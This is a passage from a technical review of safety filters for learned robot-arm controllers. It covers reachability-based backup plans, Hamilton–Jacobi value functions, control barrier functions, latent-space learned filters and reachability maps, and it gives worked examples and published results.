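*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) applied the verified stop to a reinforcement-learning policy. The policy chooses from a family of simple plans with known reachable sets, and the safeguard replaces any unsafe choice with a safe plan. The experiments used a simulated car and drone rather than a robot arm.

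Jung and colleagues argue that this restriction would remove what makes imitation policies useful. A diffusion policy can produce motions too complicated for any simple family to contain. RAIL (Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning) therefore lets the policy plan freely and restricts only the backup plan to a simple family.

The diffusion policy outputs a plan of 32 actions. The robot executes the first 8 or 16, which Jung and colleagues call the head plan, before the policy plans again. While the arm executes one head plan, RAIL processes the next as follows.

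1. Predict the robot's state and observation at the end of the current head plan, and have the policy plan from there.
2. Compute the volume the arm would sweep during the new head plan, and check it against the obstacles.
3. Search for a backup plan that starts at the end of the new head plan and brings the arm safely to a stop. An adapted version of Holmes and colleagues' planner does this.
4. If both checks succeed, approve the head plan and store the new backup. If either fails, continue with the backup stored earlier.

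Once the arm has come to rest, RAIL prepares another backup and gives the policy a new chance. The policy itself needs no retraining.

The swept-volume check needs a limit on how much each joint can accelerate between actions. RAIL takes this limit from the demonstrations and adds a small margin. This weakens it as a safeguard against out-of-distribution commands, because a policy might accelerate the arm harder than the demonstrators did, and the arm could then leave the checked volume. A limit based on the motors would be safer but would make the volume larger.

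### How well RAIL worked

The first tests used a point-shaped robot in two simulated mazes. The team included collisions in the policy's training data so that safety would be a new requirement at run time. In the larger maze, the diffusion policy always reached the goal, but only 15% of episodes were free of violations. Steering the policy with a network trained to recognize unsafe actions raised this to 18%. The backup planner alone was always safe but reached the goal in 49% of episodes, because it couldn't plan far ahead. With RAIL, the policy reached the goal safely in 95% of episodes. Interventions became rarer as the policy's training progressed, even though the training did not reward safety.

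The arm task was to pick up a can among clutter and place it in a bin. Jung and colleagues tested a diffusion policy and ACT, another imitation policy that outputs action chunks, in 50 episodes for each of five random seeds.

| Controller | Success | Time steps in collision | Success without collision | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 27.2% | 58% | 723 steps |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 0% | 68% | 1,385 steps |
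| ACT | 74% | 35.4% | 62% | 1,435 steps |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 0% | 58% | 1,294 steps |

RAIL eliminated the collisions, although Beaudin and colleagues later recorded some with the published code. The RAIL paper also makes the more surprising claim that hard constraints can improve a policy's performance. This is true for the diffusion policy if only collision-free successes count. Its overall success rate fell by 10 percentage points because some of its successes had depended on pushing the clutter aside. For ACT, the collision-free and overall success rates both fell.

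How long the arm acts before replanning also affected the results. Across eight versions of the diffusion policy, RAIL raised collision-free success by an average of 9.25 percentage points with head plans of 8 actions, but only 2.25 with 16. For ACT, the average went from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 7.2. This is probably because RAIL accepts or rejects each head plan as a whole, so when a long plan has a collision near the end, RAIL also discards the good actions before it.

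On a real Franka arm, RAIL guided a bottle past wine glasses and stacked blocks, taking 0.42 seconds per plan. The paper gives no success rate for this test. RAIL also has to predict what the policy will observe after each head plan. This is feasible when the observations are joint angles and object positions, as they were here, but much harder when the policy uses camera images.

### Spheres and learned reachable sets

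Michaux, Li and colleagues reduced the excess volume by building the reachable set from spheres. Their planner, SPARROWS, encloses each joint in a ball and each link in a tapered capsule, formed by stretching a skin around two neighboring balls. For each short time interval, it uses overlapping spheres to cover all the space the capsules could sweep through. Checking a sphere against an obstacle takes one distance calculation, because the two do not touch if the distance from the sphere's center to the obstacle exceeds the sphere's radius.

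Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, trained a neural network to predict the spheres. Their planner, CROWS, has to allow for the network's errors. For a true ball with center c and radius r, and a predicted one with center ĉ and radius r̂, they calculate

δ = max(‖c − ĉ‖ + r − r̂, 0),

which is how much the predicted ball must grow to contain the true one. They compute δ for 100,000 examples that the network was not trained on, and enlarge every future prediction by the amount that was sufficient in 99.9% of them. This technique is called conformal prediction. For a seven-joint arm with eight balls, it gives a probability of about 99.2% that the enlarged set contains the arm during one time interval.

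The probability for a whole plan is lower. If a plan had 100 intervals, like those of Holmes and colleagues, adding up the permitted errors would guarantee a probability of only about 20%. The true probability should be much higher, because errors in neighboring intervals probably occur together. The guarantee holds for plans drawn at random from the same distribution as the examples, but an optimizer may favor plans for which the network underestimates the volume.

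The published error figures are also hard to reconcile. The average error is 0.87 centimeters for the centers and 0.12 centimeters for the radii, so δ should average at least 0.75 centimeters. But the enlargements that supposedly cover 99.9% of cases range from 0.05 to 0.75 centimeters, depending on the joint.

Kwon and colleagues compared the planners on a simulated seven-joint arm among randomly placed 20-centimeter cubes, with 100 trials for each number of cubes. One planner was cuRobo, which checks for collisions only at separate instants.

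| Planner | Successes, 10 cubes | Successes, 20 cubes | Successes, 40 cubes | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARROWS | 87 | 62 | 40 | 0 |
| CROWS | 87 | 58 | 37 | 0 |
| Holmes and colleagues | 56 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| cuRobo | 59 | 45 | 22 | 41, 55 and 78 |

Tighter sets helped, although speed explains part of the difference. With 40 cubes, Holmes and colleagues' planner averaged 0.51 seconds per step, just over the 0.5-second limit, while SPARROWS averaged 0.24. CROWS averaged 0.21, a small gain given that it replaces a proof with a probabilistic guarantee.

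### Obstacles, or the arm's own links?

Most of these results concern obstacles, and a filter that checks only for obstacles will not stop an arm from colliding with itself. Kwon and colleagues state that they did not check for self-collision. Jung and colleagues define safety as avoiding obstacles and staying within limits on joint angles and speeds, without mentioning self-collision. The project page for *Can't Touch This* lists self-collision among the dangers a planner must rule out. Michaux, Li and colleagues put a thin virtual barrier between two arms in one demonstration to keep the arms apart.

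To prevent self-collision, Holmes and colleagues treat the Fetch's body as an obstacle, which keeps the arm from folding back onto it. For collisions between links, an appendix adds a constraint for each pair that could touch. The planner computes the set of all differences between a point on one link and a point on the other. If this set does not contain zero, the links can't touch. The planner compares the links over the same hundredth of a second and for the same plan, so it doesn't count it as a collision when two links pass through the same place at different times. The paper reports no separate test of this constraint.

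The paper's example list of link pairs to check for self-collision on a four-link arm leaves out neighboring links, because they always meet at their shared joint. On a two-link arm, the upper arm and forearm are neighbors, so only the elbow's joint limit would keep them from folding together. A complete safeguard needs joint limits for neighboring links and a self-collision check for all other pairs.

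Over-approximation rules out more safe motions here than with distant obstacles, because the parts of an arm are always close together. If the shoulder and hand of the arm with 0.4 and 0.3 meter links are each enclosed in a ball with a radius of 7 centimeters, the balls touch when the elbow is bent about 164 degrees from straight. With a radius of 14.6 centimeters, they touch at 133 degrees, and the filter would forbid a large range of useful postures near the base.

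### Stopping in a folded or loaded posture

The proof guarantees that the arm can stop, but not that it can move again afterward. In the opening example, the elbow stops at 158 degrees, 2 degrees from its limit. The arm can deadlock there without violating the guarantee. Beaudin and colleagues' arm did deadlock when X-Safe's fallback was a plain stop.

The backup planner could make this less likely. Its constraints ensure safety, so engineers can choose what it optimizes. RAIL can minimize the difference between the backup plan and the policy's plan, which may preserve the policy's tendency to fold the arm. Rewarding distance between the hand and shoulder would instead make the arm extend as it brakes, whenever there is room.

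A heavy load makes the arm harder to stop. If it raises the inertia at the elbow by half, the same motor torque slows the elbow by only 200 degrees per second each second, and the stop from 152 degrees ends at 161, past the limit. A stop that the software verified for an empty gripper is therefore not valid for a loaded one unless the calculation allows for the heaviest possible load. ARMOUR addresses this problem by accounting for uncertain mass.

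Once the arm has stopped, folding it makes a load easier to hold. Holding two kilograms at the end of the arm takes about 13.7 newton-meters of torque at the shoulder when the arm is stretched out horizontally. With the elbow bent 170 degrees, the load is at most 11.7 centimeters from the shoulder and takes no more than 2.3 newton-meters to hold.

A held object's size can be a greater problem than its weight. If the object extends 10 centimeters beyond the hand, in line with the forearm, it makes the forearm effectively as long as the upper arm. When the arm folds fully, the end of the object reaches the shoulder, whereas an empty hand would stop 10 centimeters short. RAIL checks whether the can hits its surroundings while the arm is placing it. To prevent this kind of fold, a filter would also have to check for collisions between the object and the arm's own links, starting when the gripper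 closes.

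## Backward reachability, barrier functions and learned safety filters

A filter that accepts only movements ending in a simple, verified stop will sometimes reject a movement that a more complex maneuver could have made safe. Backward reachability removes this restriction. It starts from the failures and works backward to find every state from which no maneuver can avoid them. These states form the backward reachable set, and the filter only has to keep the arm out of it.

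### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The classical way to find this set is Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give a version for robots that act in discrete time steps. A margin function ℓ(s) measures how far state s is from failure and turns negative once the robot has failed. The value function V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from s, if it does its best to avoid failure. It satisfies the Bellman equation

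V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the best possible action, whichever is lower.

Take the elbow with a limit at 160 degrees and brakes that slow it by 300 degrees per second each second. Its margin is 160 − q. For a single joint closing at speed v, the value function has a simple formula,

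V = 160 − q − v²/600,

which is the room left after the hardest possible stop. At 150 degrees and 60 degrees per second, the margin is 10 and the value is 4. If the elbow brakes fully for a fiftieth of a second, it reaches 151.14 degrees at 54 degrees per second, where the value is still 4. Coasting would lower the value to 2.8, and accelerating would lower it to about 1.5. The best action therefore preserves a value of 4, as the Bellman equation requires.

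At 159 degrees and the same speed, the margin is 1 but the value is −5, because the elbow can no longer stop in time. The unsafe set, where V is negative, therefore includes many states that are not failures themselves. Its boundary, V = 0, is the viability condition that Del Prete used to limit joint accelerations.

The simplest filter uses the policy's action while the value is safely positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value. Because commands come at intervals, Nakamura and colleagues compare the value of the predicted next state with a small threshold. With a threshold of half a degree and 50 commands per second, the filter would intervene on an elbow coasting at 60 degrees per second at about 152.3 degrees, then brake it as hard as possible. They list this abruptness as a limitation, since gentler actions may also be safe and suit the task better.

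### Why a grid cannot cover a seven-joint arm

Most systems have no formula for V. The traditional solution is to store a value at every point of a grid and apply the Bellman equation until the values stop changing. With 50 angles and 50 speeds, one joint needs 2,500 grid points and two joints need 6.25 million. Seven joints need about 6 × 10²³. With only ten values per variable, the grid would still have 10¹⁴ points and take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Neighboring angles would then be tens of degrees apart, much too coarse to detect self-collision.

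Joint limits avoid this problem if each joint always has a fixed amount of braking available, because each joint then has its own formula. Self-collision still has the problem because it depends on all the joints together. Engineers can either train a neural network to approximate V or write a simpler function by hand and try to show that it keeps the arm safe.

### Control barrier functions

A hand-written function of this kind is usually a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the standard theory. The function h is zero or positive throughout the safe set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

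dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the gain α is a positive number. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the robot always has a command that satisfies this condition, any sufficiently smooth controller that chooses such commands keeps it in the safe set.

Suppose the policy commands the elbow's speed v, and let h = 160 − q, where q is the elbow angle in degrees. The condition becomes v ≤ α(160 − q). With a gain α of 5 per second, the elbow may close at up to 50 degrees per second when it is at 150 degrees, but only 10 when it is at 158.

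With several joints and barriers, software finds the permitted command u closest to the policy's command by solving a quadratic program:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh for every barrier.

Each condition is linear in u, so the permitted commands at any instant form a polytope. The quadratic program projects the policy's command onto this polytope.

To prevent self-collision, engineers can enclose two parts of the arm in balls and let h be the gap between them. Suppose the gap is 20 millimeters and closes by 2 millimeters for each degree the shoulder turns and by 4 for each degree the elbow turns. With a gain of 5 per second, the gap may close at no more than 5 times its current size per second, or 100 millimeters per second. If the policy commands 20 degrees per second at the shoulder and 30 at the elbow, the gap would close at 160 millimeters per second. The quadratic program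 reduces the joint speeds to 14 and 18 degrees per second, which brings the closing speed down to 100 millimeters per second. It slows the elbow by twice as much as the shoulder because the elbow has twice the effect on the gap.

### Barriers that nobody has verified

The theory applies only if a suitable command exists in every state of the safe set. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Taekyung Kim (2026) argues that roboticists often skip this check and declare a robot safe after choosing a geometric formula, such as the distance to an obstacle, and citing the theorem. Kim calls such a formula a candidate barrier until somebody shows that it satisfies the condition within the motors' limits. Without that proof, the argument is circular because it assumes that a safe controller exists. Kim shows that the same assumption could "prove" the safety of a robot that is touching a wall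 and moving into it at the speed of light.

The elbow barrier has the same weakness. With a gain of 10, it lets the elbow close at 90 degrees per second until it reaches 151 degrees. To obey the barrier from there, the elbow would have to decelerate at 900 degrees per second squared, three times what its brakes can deliver. It would cross the limit at 52 degrees per second and stop at 164.5 degrees. A gain of 3 avoids this because the elbow starts slowing at 130 degrees and never needs to decelerate at more than 270 degrees per second squared, but it then moves slowly through a large part of its range.

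This problem does not appear in many demonstrations because they assume that the joints reach any commanded speed instantly. The controller can then always stop the arm by commanding zero speed, so even a crude rule keeps it safe. Kim simulated a three-joint arm among fixed obstacles, and it never collided in 100 trials per setting, whether the controller used a barrier function or only checked that the next position was clear.

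The result was very different for a simulated point robot with inertia. The crude rule, which looked two steps (0.02 seconds) ahead, led to collisions in 87 to 93% of trials. A barrier designed for systems with inertia prevented all collisions when its two gains were at most 2, but with gains of 5 the robot collided in 50 to 82% of trials. Kim points out that the collision-free trials do not prove that the low gains are safe.

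Moving obstacles also make safety harder. In another of Kim's simulations, a barrier filter cut a speed-controlled robot's collision rate among 20 moving obstacles from 19.4% to 10.8%, a useful reduction but far from a guarantee of safety.

### What would make a barrier trustworthy

In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) agree with Kim and distinguish two reasons why a quadratic program may have no solution. One is that the safe set itself may be impossible to maintain. For example, no formula can be a valid barrier for the set "any speed, as long as the angle is at most 160 degrees". Engineers must then shrink the set, for instance by using the formula for V as the barrier, or change the system, for instance by fitting stronger brakes.

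In other cases, the safe set is fine but the formula or gain is wrong. Lowering the gain is not always the cautious choice. In one example, a system drifts toward the edge of its safe set and would come to rest there by itself, but a low gain demands a slower approach than the actuators can enforce. Doubling the gain fixes this.

Lin and colleagues also prove that engineers can change a valid barrier's values at any finite number of points inside the safe set without changing the set. A posture with a barrier value of 0.8 is therefore not necessarily safer than one with a value of 0.4.

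Researchers had worked on the gap between commanded and actual speeds for years before Kim's critique. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) acknowledged that a speed-based barrier on a six-joint arm could not guarantee safety because it ignored the arm's dynamics, and that the outcome depended on the gain α. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) proved that such a barrier works if the robot tracks the safe speed quickly enough. For robot arms, *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (2022) gives the condition λ > α, where λ is the rate at which the error in joint speed shrinks. If α is 5 per second, the error must halve in less than 0.14 seconds.

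This is a substantial answer to Kim, because engineers can measure how well an arm tracks its commands. It still depends on the motors, because an elbow that already needs more braking than its motor can provide will not achieve any promised tracking rate. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) extends the approach to other simplified models, but it also assumes that the simple and full models are suitably linked. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds a conservative layer to allow for differences between the two models.

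### Adding constraints after training

A barrier can enforce a constraint that the policy never encountered in training. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) shows this with ConstrainedMimic, a filter for policies that make a humanoid robot imitate a person's movements. The paper applies the filter to two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, without retraining them. Both take a reference motion and output joint targets.

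ConstrainedMimic can correct the reference motion before it reaches the policy, correct the policy's output, or do both. Its barriers cover joint limits, the gaps between parts of the body, and balance. To correct the output, it calculates the motor torques that the joint targets would produce, uses the robot's equations of motion to find the nearest torques that satisfy the barriers, and converts these back into joint targets. Using the equations of motion accounts for inertia, which speed-based barriers ignore.

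The self-collision test is one of the closest in the literature to arm folding. In simulation, the reference motion made the robot cross its arms so that they collided. Morton and colleagues ran 100 trials per method at different speeds and barrier settings.

| What the filter corrected | TWIST2: frames in violation | TWIST2: deepest violation | SONIC: frames in violation | SONIC: deepest violation |
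|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6% | 97.4 mm | 37.7% | 100.4 mm |
| Reference motion | 8.5% | 12.1 mm | 7.5% | 52.9 mm |
| Policy's output | 0.35% | 0.50 mm | 1.24% | 0.43 mm |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.03 mm | 0.00% | 0.00 mm |

Correcting only the reference was not enough, because the policies overshot it. Correcting the output removed almost all of the violation, and the remaining violations averaged less than a millimeter deep. A self-collision constraint therefore needs to act on the final joint commands, even if the policy receives a safe reference.

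On a real Unitree G1, Morton and colleagues tested only a "karate chop" toward a table, with a barrier between the hand and the table. They did not test self-collision on the hardware. Correcting only the output allowed small violations during fast movements, probably because the model of the robot's dynamics was imperfect. They therefore recommend correcting both.

ConstrainedMimic also lacks the formal guarantee. When the barriers conflict with each other or with the torque limits, the quadratic program may have no solution, so the software allows violations but penalizes them heavily. The theory also assumes continuous control, while the software makes discrete corrections. According to the paper, this difference is negligible at about 1,000 corrections per second but can cause noticeable violations at 50. All versions ran at 1,000 or more corrections per second on a desktop computer,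 even with over 300 constraints.

Barriers also constrain only the next step. In one simulation, the humanoid had to walk under a bar at head height. It could satisfy the barrier by crouching or by leaning back, but leaning back made it unstable. An arm folded on the wrong side of its base has a similar problem, because it may have to move away from its target to get around the base. A barrier can stop the arm from hitting the base but doesn't plan the detour.

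### A filter that protects only the hand

A collision filter for a VLA has to let the robot touch the object it is meant to grasp while keeping it away from everything else. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify that object from the VLA itself. They found that one of π0.5's attention heads, which weight different parts of the input, reliably focuses on the object the arm is approaching. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at each step.

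KNOWS encloses the hand and every object in ellipsoids and uses a barrier to keep the hand away from the obstacles. In simulated tasks with moving obstacles, collisions occurred in an average of 76.3% of episodes without a filter, across four groups of tasks. A filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start, reduced this only to 70.8%, while KNOWS reduced it to 26.9%. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS averaged 27.4%, somewhat worse than the 20.8% of the simpler filter, which used exact positions from the simulator.

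For arm folding, the choice of robot model matters more than these results. KNOWS does not constrain the elbow, the upper arm or contact between the robot's own links, and Park and colleagues report occasional elbow and upper-arm collisions. Adding the robot's base as an obstacle would keep the hand, but not the elbow, away from it.

Park and colleagues suggest either modeling the controller that converts the VLA's hand movements into joint commands or moving the filter to a lower level. ConstrainedMimic's output filter already works at that lower level. An arm could combine the two methods, identifying obstacles with attention and using joint-level barriers to avoid hitting them or itself.

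### Filters learned from images

Some failures have no convenient formula, such as candy spilling from an open bag, which depends on how the bag deforms and where the candy lies inside it. To handle these failures, Nakamura and colleagues compute an approximate HJ value function with a world model. This neural network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how actions will change it. They replace the margin function with a classifier trained on labeled failures.

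The latent state is far too large for a grid, so a network learns V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions. The equation becomes

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z is the latent state, z′ the predicted next one and γ a number slightly below 1. This makes repeated updates converge to a single answer, but it gives distant failures a little less weight.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe sequence, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 episodes, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and increased safe successes from 64% to 80%.

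On a real Franka arm, the team filtered a diffusion policy that tended to lift an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. Candy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single piece. A better policy spilled one piece in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

The training data included 150 demonstrations in which candy spilled, because the filter can only anticipate failures that the world model has learned to predict. Collecting such data for self-collision on a real robot would mean repeatedly driving the arm into itself, and it would be unnecessary because software can calculate self-collision from the joint angles. Learned filters are more useful for failures such as spills.

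### Stating constraints in words

A separate filter for every kind of failure would be impractical for a general-purpose robot. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single HJ filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box." The filter takes its inputs from π0.5's vision-language component. When it rejects an action, it generates candidates and, among those it considers safe, chooses the one closest to the original instead of always taking the safest action.

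The filter was tested in simulation with scripted controllers that ignored the instructions. When the task was to move a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6.4%. The filter did respond to the wording of the instructions, since in a separate block-moving test the arm touched objects the instruction did not mention in 74% of runs and forbidden ones in 26%. With objects absent from the filter's training, collisions with the forbidden one rose to 52%.

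Part of the problem was that the filter had limited information about the arm's posture. Tabbara and colleagues defined a collision as contact with any part of the arm, but the filter received only camera images and the hand's pose and gripper position, not the joint angles. The wrist camera showed little of the arm, and the other camera's images didn't show whether a link was touching an obstacle or merely in front of it. In a stacking task, the filter sometimes moved the arm partly out of view, which left it with even less information about posture.

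Giving the filter the joint angles would improve it, but not enough. A version with the complete simulated state, including the arm's, still collided in 46% of block-moving episodes. In wiping, it collided in 48% of episodes, compared with 72% for the camera-based filter. The learned value function therefore seems to be a major source of error.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general vision-language models could label the failures needed for training. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95.2% of safe images but only 56.4% of failures. A filter trained on such labels would learn to treat many failures as safe, so the team used distances from the simulator instead.

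### When the filter is out of distribution

A learned filter can fail in unfamiliar situations just as the policy can. Nakamura and colleagues' filter still worked with new colors of Skittles bag, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer. For one of them, the filter did intervene before the spill. Both the observation and the bag's response to the robot's actions were out of distribution.

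Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make a dangerous action look safe. They trained one on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. For actions that would take the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

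Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliarity as a failure. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u. The margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ a positive scaling factor. The margin is therefore negative if the robot has failed or if the prediction is too uncertain. HJ reachability then steers the robot away from states that would inevitably lead to either.

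UNISafe sets the threshold ε by conformal prediction on familiar data held out of training. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, which is the more dangerous error. The threshold also needs careful tuning. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 cut UNISafe's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states from 94% to 71%.

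In the main manipulation test, a simulated Franka arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without making the top block fall. Seo and colleagues tested each method from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
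| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it also increased the intervention rate fivefold and made the robot run out of time more often. The cruder measure of unfamiliarity does not distinguish unfamiliar situations from merely unpredictable ones, which made the filter so cautious that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real Franka arm when the team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower.

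For arm folding, this approach could keep the arm near postures in the world model's training data, but UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If the arm starts up folded in an unfamiliar way, every action may lead to a state that the filter counts as a failure, and the filter's predictions about how to escape are unreliable. The joint sensors and the model of the arm's shape still work in that posture, so a geometric check can identify which movements would open the arm and which would make it collide with itself.

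## Correcting commands before they reach the policy

Some learned controllers receive a target for the hand from a person, a planner or another model, and the policy works out how to move the joints. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as common in humanoid robots. The target itself may be impossible or dangerous, so it can make sense to correct it before it reaches the policy. Deniz and colleagues did this by keeping their humanoid's targets away from its torso. Morton and colleagues note that correcting the reference motion also generally keeps the robot's movements in distribution, whereas correcting the policy's output can push them out of it.

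### Reachability maps

A robot hand may be able to reach a position in some orientations but not others. *RM4D* (2024) distinguishes the reachable workspace, the positions the hand can reach in at least one orientation, from the dexterous workspace, the positions it can reach in every orientation. A reachability map records which orientations the hand can reach at each position.

Lu, Ma and Pan (2026), in *RichMap*, build such a map by drawing random configurations within the joint limits and discarding any in which the arm hits itself. Forward kinematics gives the hand pose for each remaining configuration. The software divides the space around the arm into small cubes and stores, for each cube, the directions in which the hand pointed when it was there. To summarize a cube in one number, it spreads test directions evenly over a sphere and computes

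coverage = (test directions within 5.7° of a stored direction) / (all test directions).

The arm with links of 0.4 and 0.3 meters and an elbow limit of 150 degrees can be fitted with a 0.1-meter hand on a wrist that turns freely. In the plane, ignoring collisions, the coverage then depends only on the distance from the shoulder to the fingertips.

| Distance from shoulder to fingertips | Share of directions available |
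|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0% |
| 15 cm | 40% |
| 25 cm | 71% |
| 50 cm | 100% |
| 75 cm | 31% |

At 15 centimeters from the shoulder, the hand has to point roughly back toward it. If the hand pointed outward, the wrist would be only 5 centimeters from the shoulder, and the elbow cannot bend that far.

*Decompose and Reorganize* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of this kind to check whether a two-armed robot can reach a target before it starts a learned skill. A cube counts as reachable if its coverage exceeds a threshold. In one demonstration, a cup sleeve lay outside the left arm's reachable region, so the check failed and the planner added a step to move the sleeve to where the arm could pick it up.

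Their check looks up only the target's position, not its orientation. With a threshold of 50%, it would accept every target 25 centimeters from the example arm's shoulder, including targets that require one of the 29% of directions the arm can't achieve. A solver that returned the closest configuration for one of these targets would press the elbow against its limit. Storing the directions avoids this mistake but takes far more memory.

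Engineers can also use the map to discourage folding. If they discard sampled configurations in which the elbow is bent more than, say, 140 degrees, the map will mark any pose that requires a tighter fold as unreachable. The arm could still fold on the way to a permitted pose, or reach that pose in a folded configuration when an open one was available, so this doesn't replace a constraint on the joints.

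The size of the cubes largely determines the map's accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested four common arms on 2 million poses each. With 5-centimeter cubes, the map wrongly accepted 3.6% to 6.3% of unreachable poses. With 2-centimeter cubes, it wrongly accepted 1.5% to 2.8%, but the map for a Franka arm grew from 11 million stored poses to 164 million. These error rates would be somewhat higher without the fifth of unreachable poses that were beyond the arm's maximum reach and therefore easy to reject.

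Lu and colleagues also ran a diffusion policy trained on one arm, an xArm6, on three others. The UR3 and UR10 often got into what they call "self-constrained poses" near the base, where their reach differed most from the xArm6's. The team compared the arms' maps and steered the policy's trajectories away from regions where the maps differed. Success rose from 64.6% to 91.3% on the UR3 and from 76.0% to 82.7% on the UR10, and barely changed on the UR5, which could already reach much the same poses as the xArm6. The task was to push two blocks into two target areas, and the guided UR3 tended to push them toward the area farther from its base, a choice it would not have had in a task with only one acceptable target.

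### Moving a target to the nearest reachable pose

A map made of cubes can reject a target, but it gives no smooth direction in which to move it. Murooka, Kumagai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Differentiable Reachability Maps for Optimization-based Humanoid Motion Generation*, replace the cubes with a smooth function f(r), which is zero or positive if the hand can reach pose r and negative if it can't. They train it as a classifier, using either a neural network or a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between two classes. The best reachable substitute for a target is then the solution of

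minimize ½‖r − r_target‖² subject to f(r) ≥ 0.

The software solves this in small steps, treating f as linear at each step. Murooka and colleagues use f to plan footsteps and to choose where a humanoid should stand while opening a door. The same calculation could correct an operator's commands.

The nearest reachable pose can be a bad choice when the target is too close to the shoulder, because it folds the elbow exactly to its limit. Requiring f(r) to exceed some positive number would leave a margin, but f does not measure distance, so engineers would have to test how large that margin is in centimeters or degrees.

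The function is also less accurate when orientation matters. Murooka and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true reachable regions of a UR10, dividing the volume the two regions share by the volume they cover together. The neural network scored 96.8% for three-dimensional positions but 89.3% for full hand poses, with most of the errors near the boundary. Far outside the reachable region, the support vector machine's function is almost flat, so the software has little indication of which way to move the target. A target a few centimeters out of reach is therefore much easier to correct than one that a faulty sensor has placed across the room.

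### RAM: one map for many arms

A new arm, or an arm with a longer tool, normally needs a new map. In *RAM*, Walter, Külz and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that takes a description of an arm and a hand pose, and estimates the probability that the arm can reach the pose without hitting itself. The training data contain 30 billion poses from 30,000 arm designs. On designs outside the training data, RAM had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on reachable and unreachable poses) of 84%, compared with 69% for a network designed to solve inverse kinematics for many arms.

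RAM recognized 94% of reachable poses but also accepted 25% of unreachable ones. Near the boundary, where a filter matters most, it accepted 49% of unreachable poses. Most of these errors come from the training labels. To label poses with less computation, Walter and colleagues divided the space of hand poses into cells and counted a whole cell as reachable if any sampled configuration landed in it. This enlarges the reachable region by up to one cell. Such an overestimate adds a safety margin when predicting where an arm might hit somebody, but here it causes the filter to accept impossible targets.

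The 25% is not directly comparable with RichMap's error rates, because Walter and colleagues tested full orientations and left out positions that were obviously too far away. Their lookup map for a single arm, made with the same cells, wrongly accepted 23%, so using one network for thousands of designs added few false acceptances.

The labels have a balanced accuracy of only 87%, which limits how accurate RAM can be. It handles conventional arms with three to seven joints, models every link as a capsule of the same radius, and does not account for obstacles. Searching for targets that RAM rates highly makes its errors worse. When Walter and colleagues used it to adjust hand trajectories, the search moved some waypoints toward poses that RAM misclassified as reachable. RAM takes about 150 nanoseconds per pose, so it is useful for comparing thousands of arm designs, but a safeguard for one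 known arm has time to run inverse kinematics on each target and check the result.

### A reachable pose without a safe path

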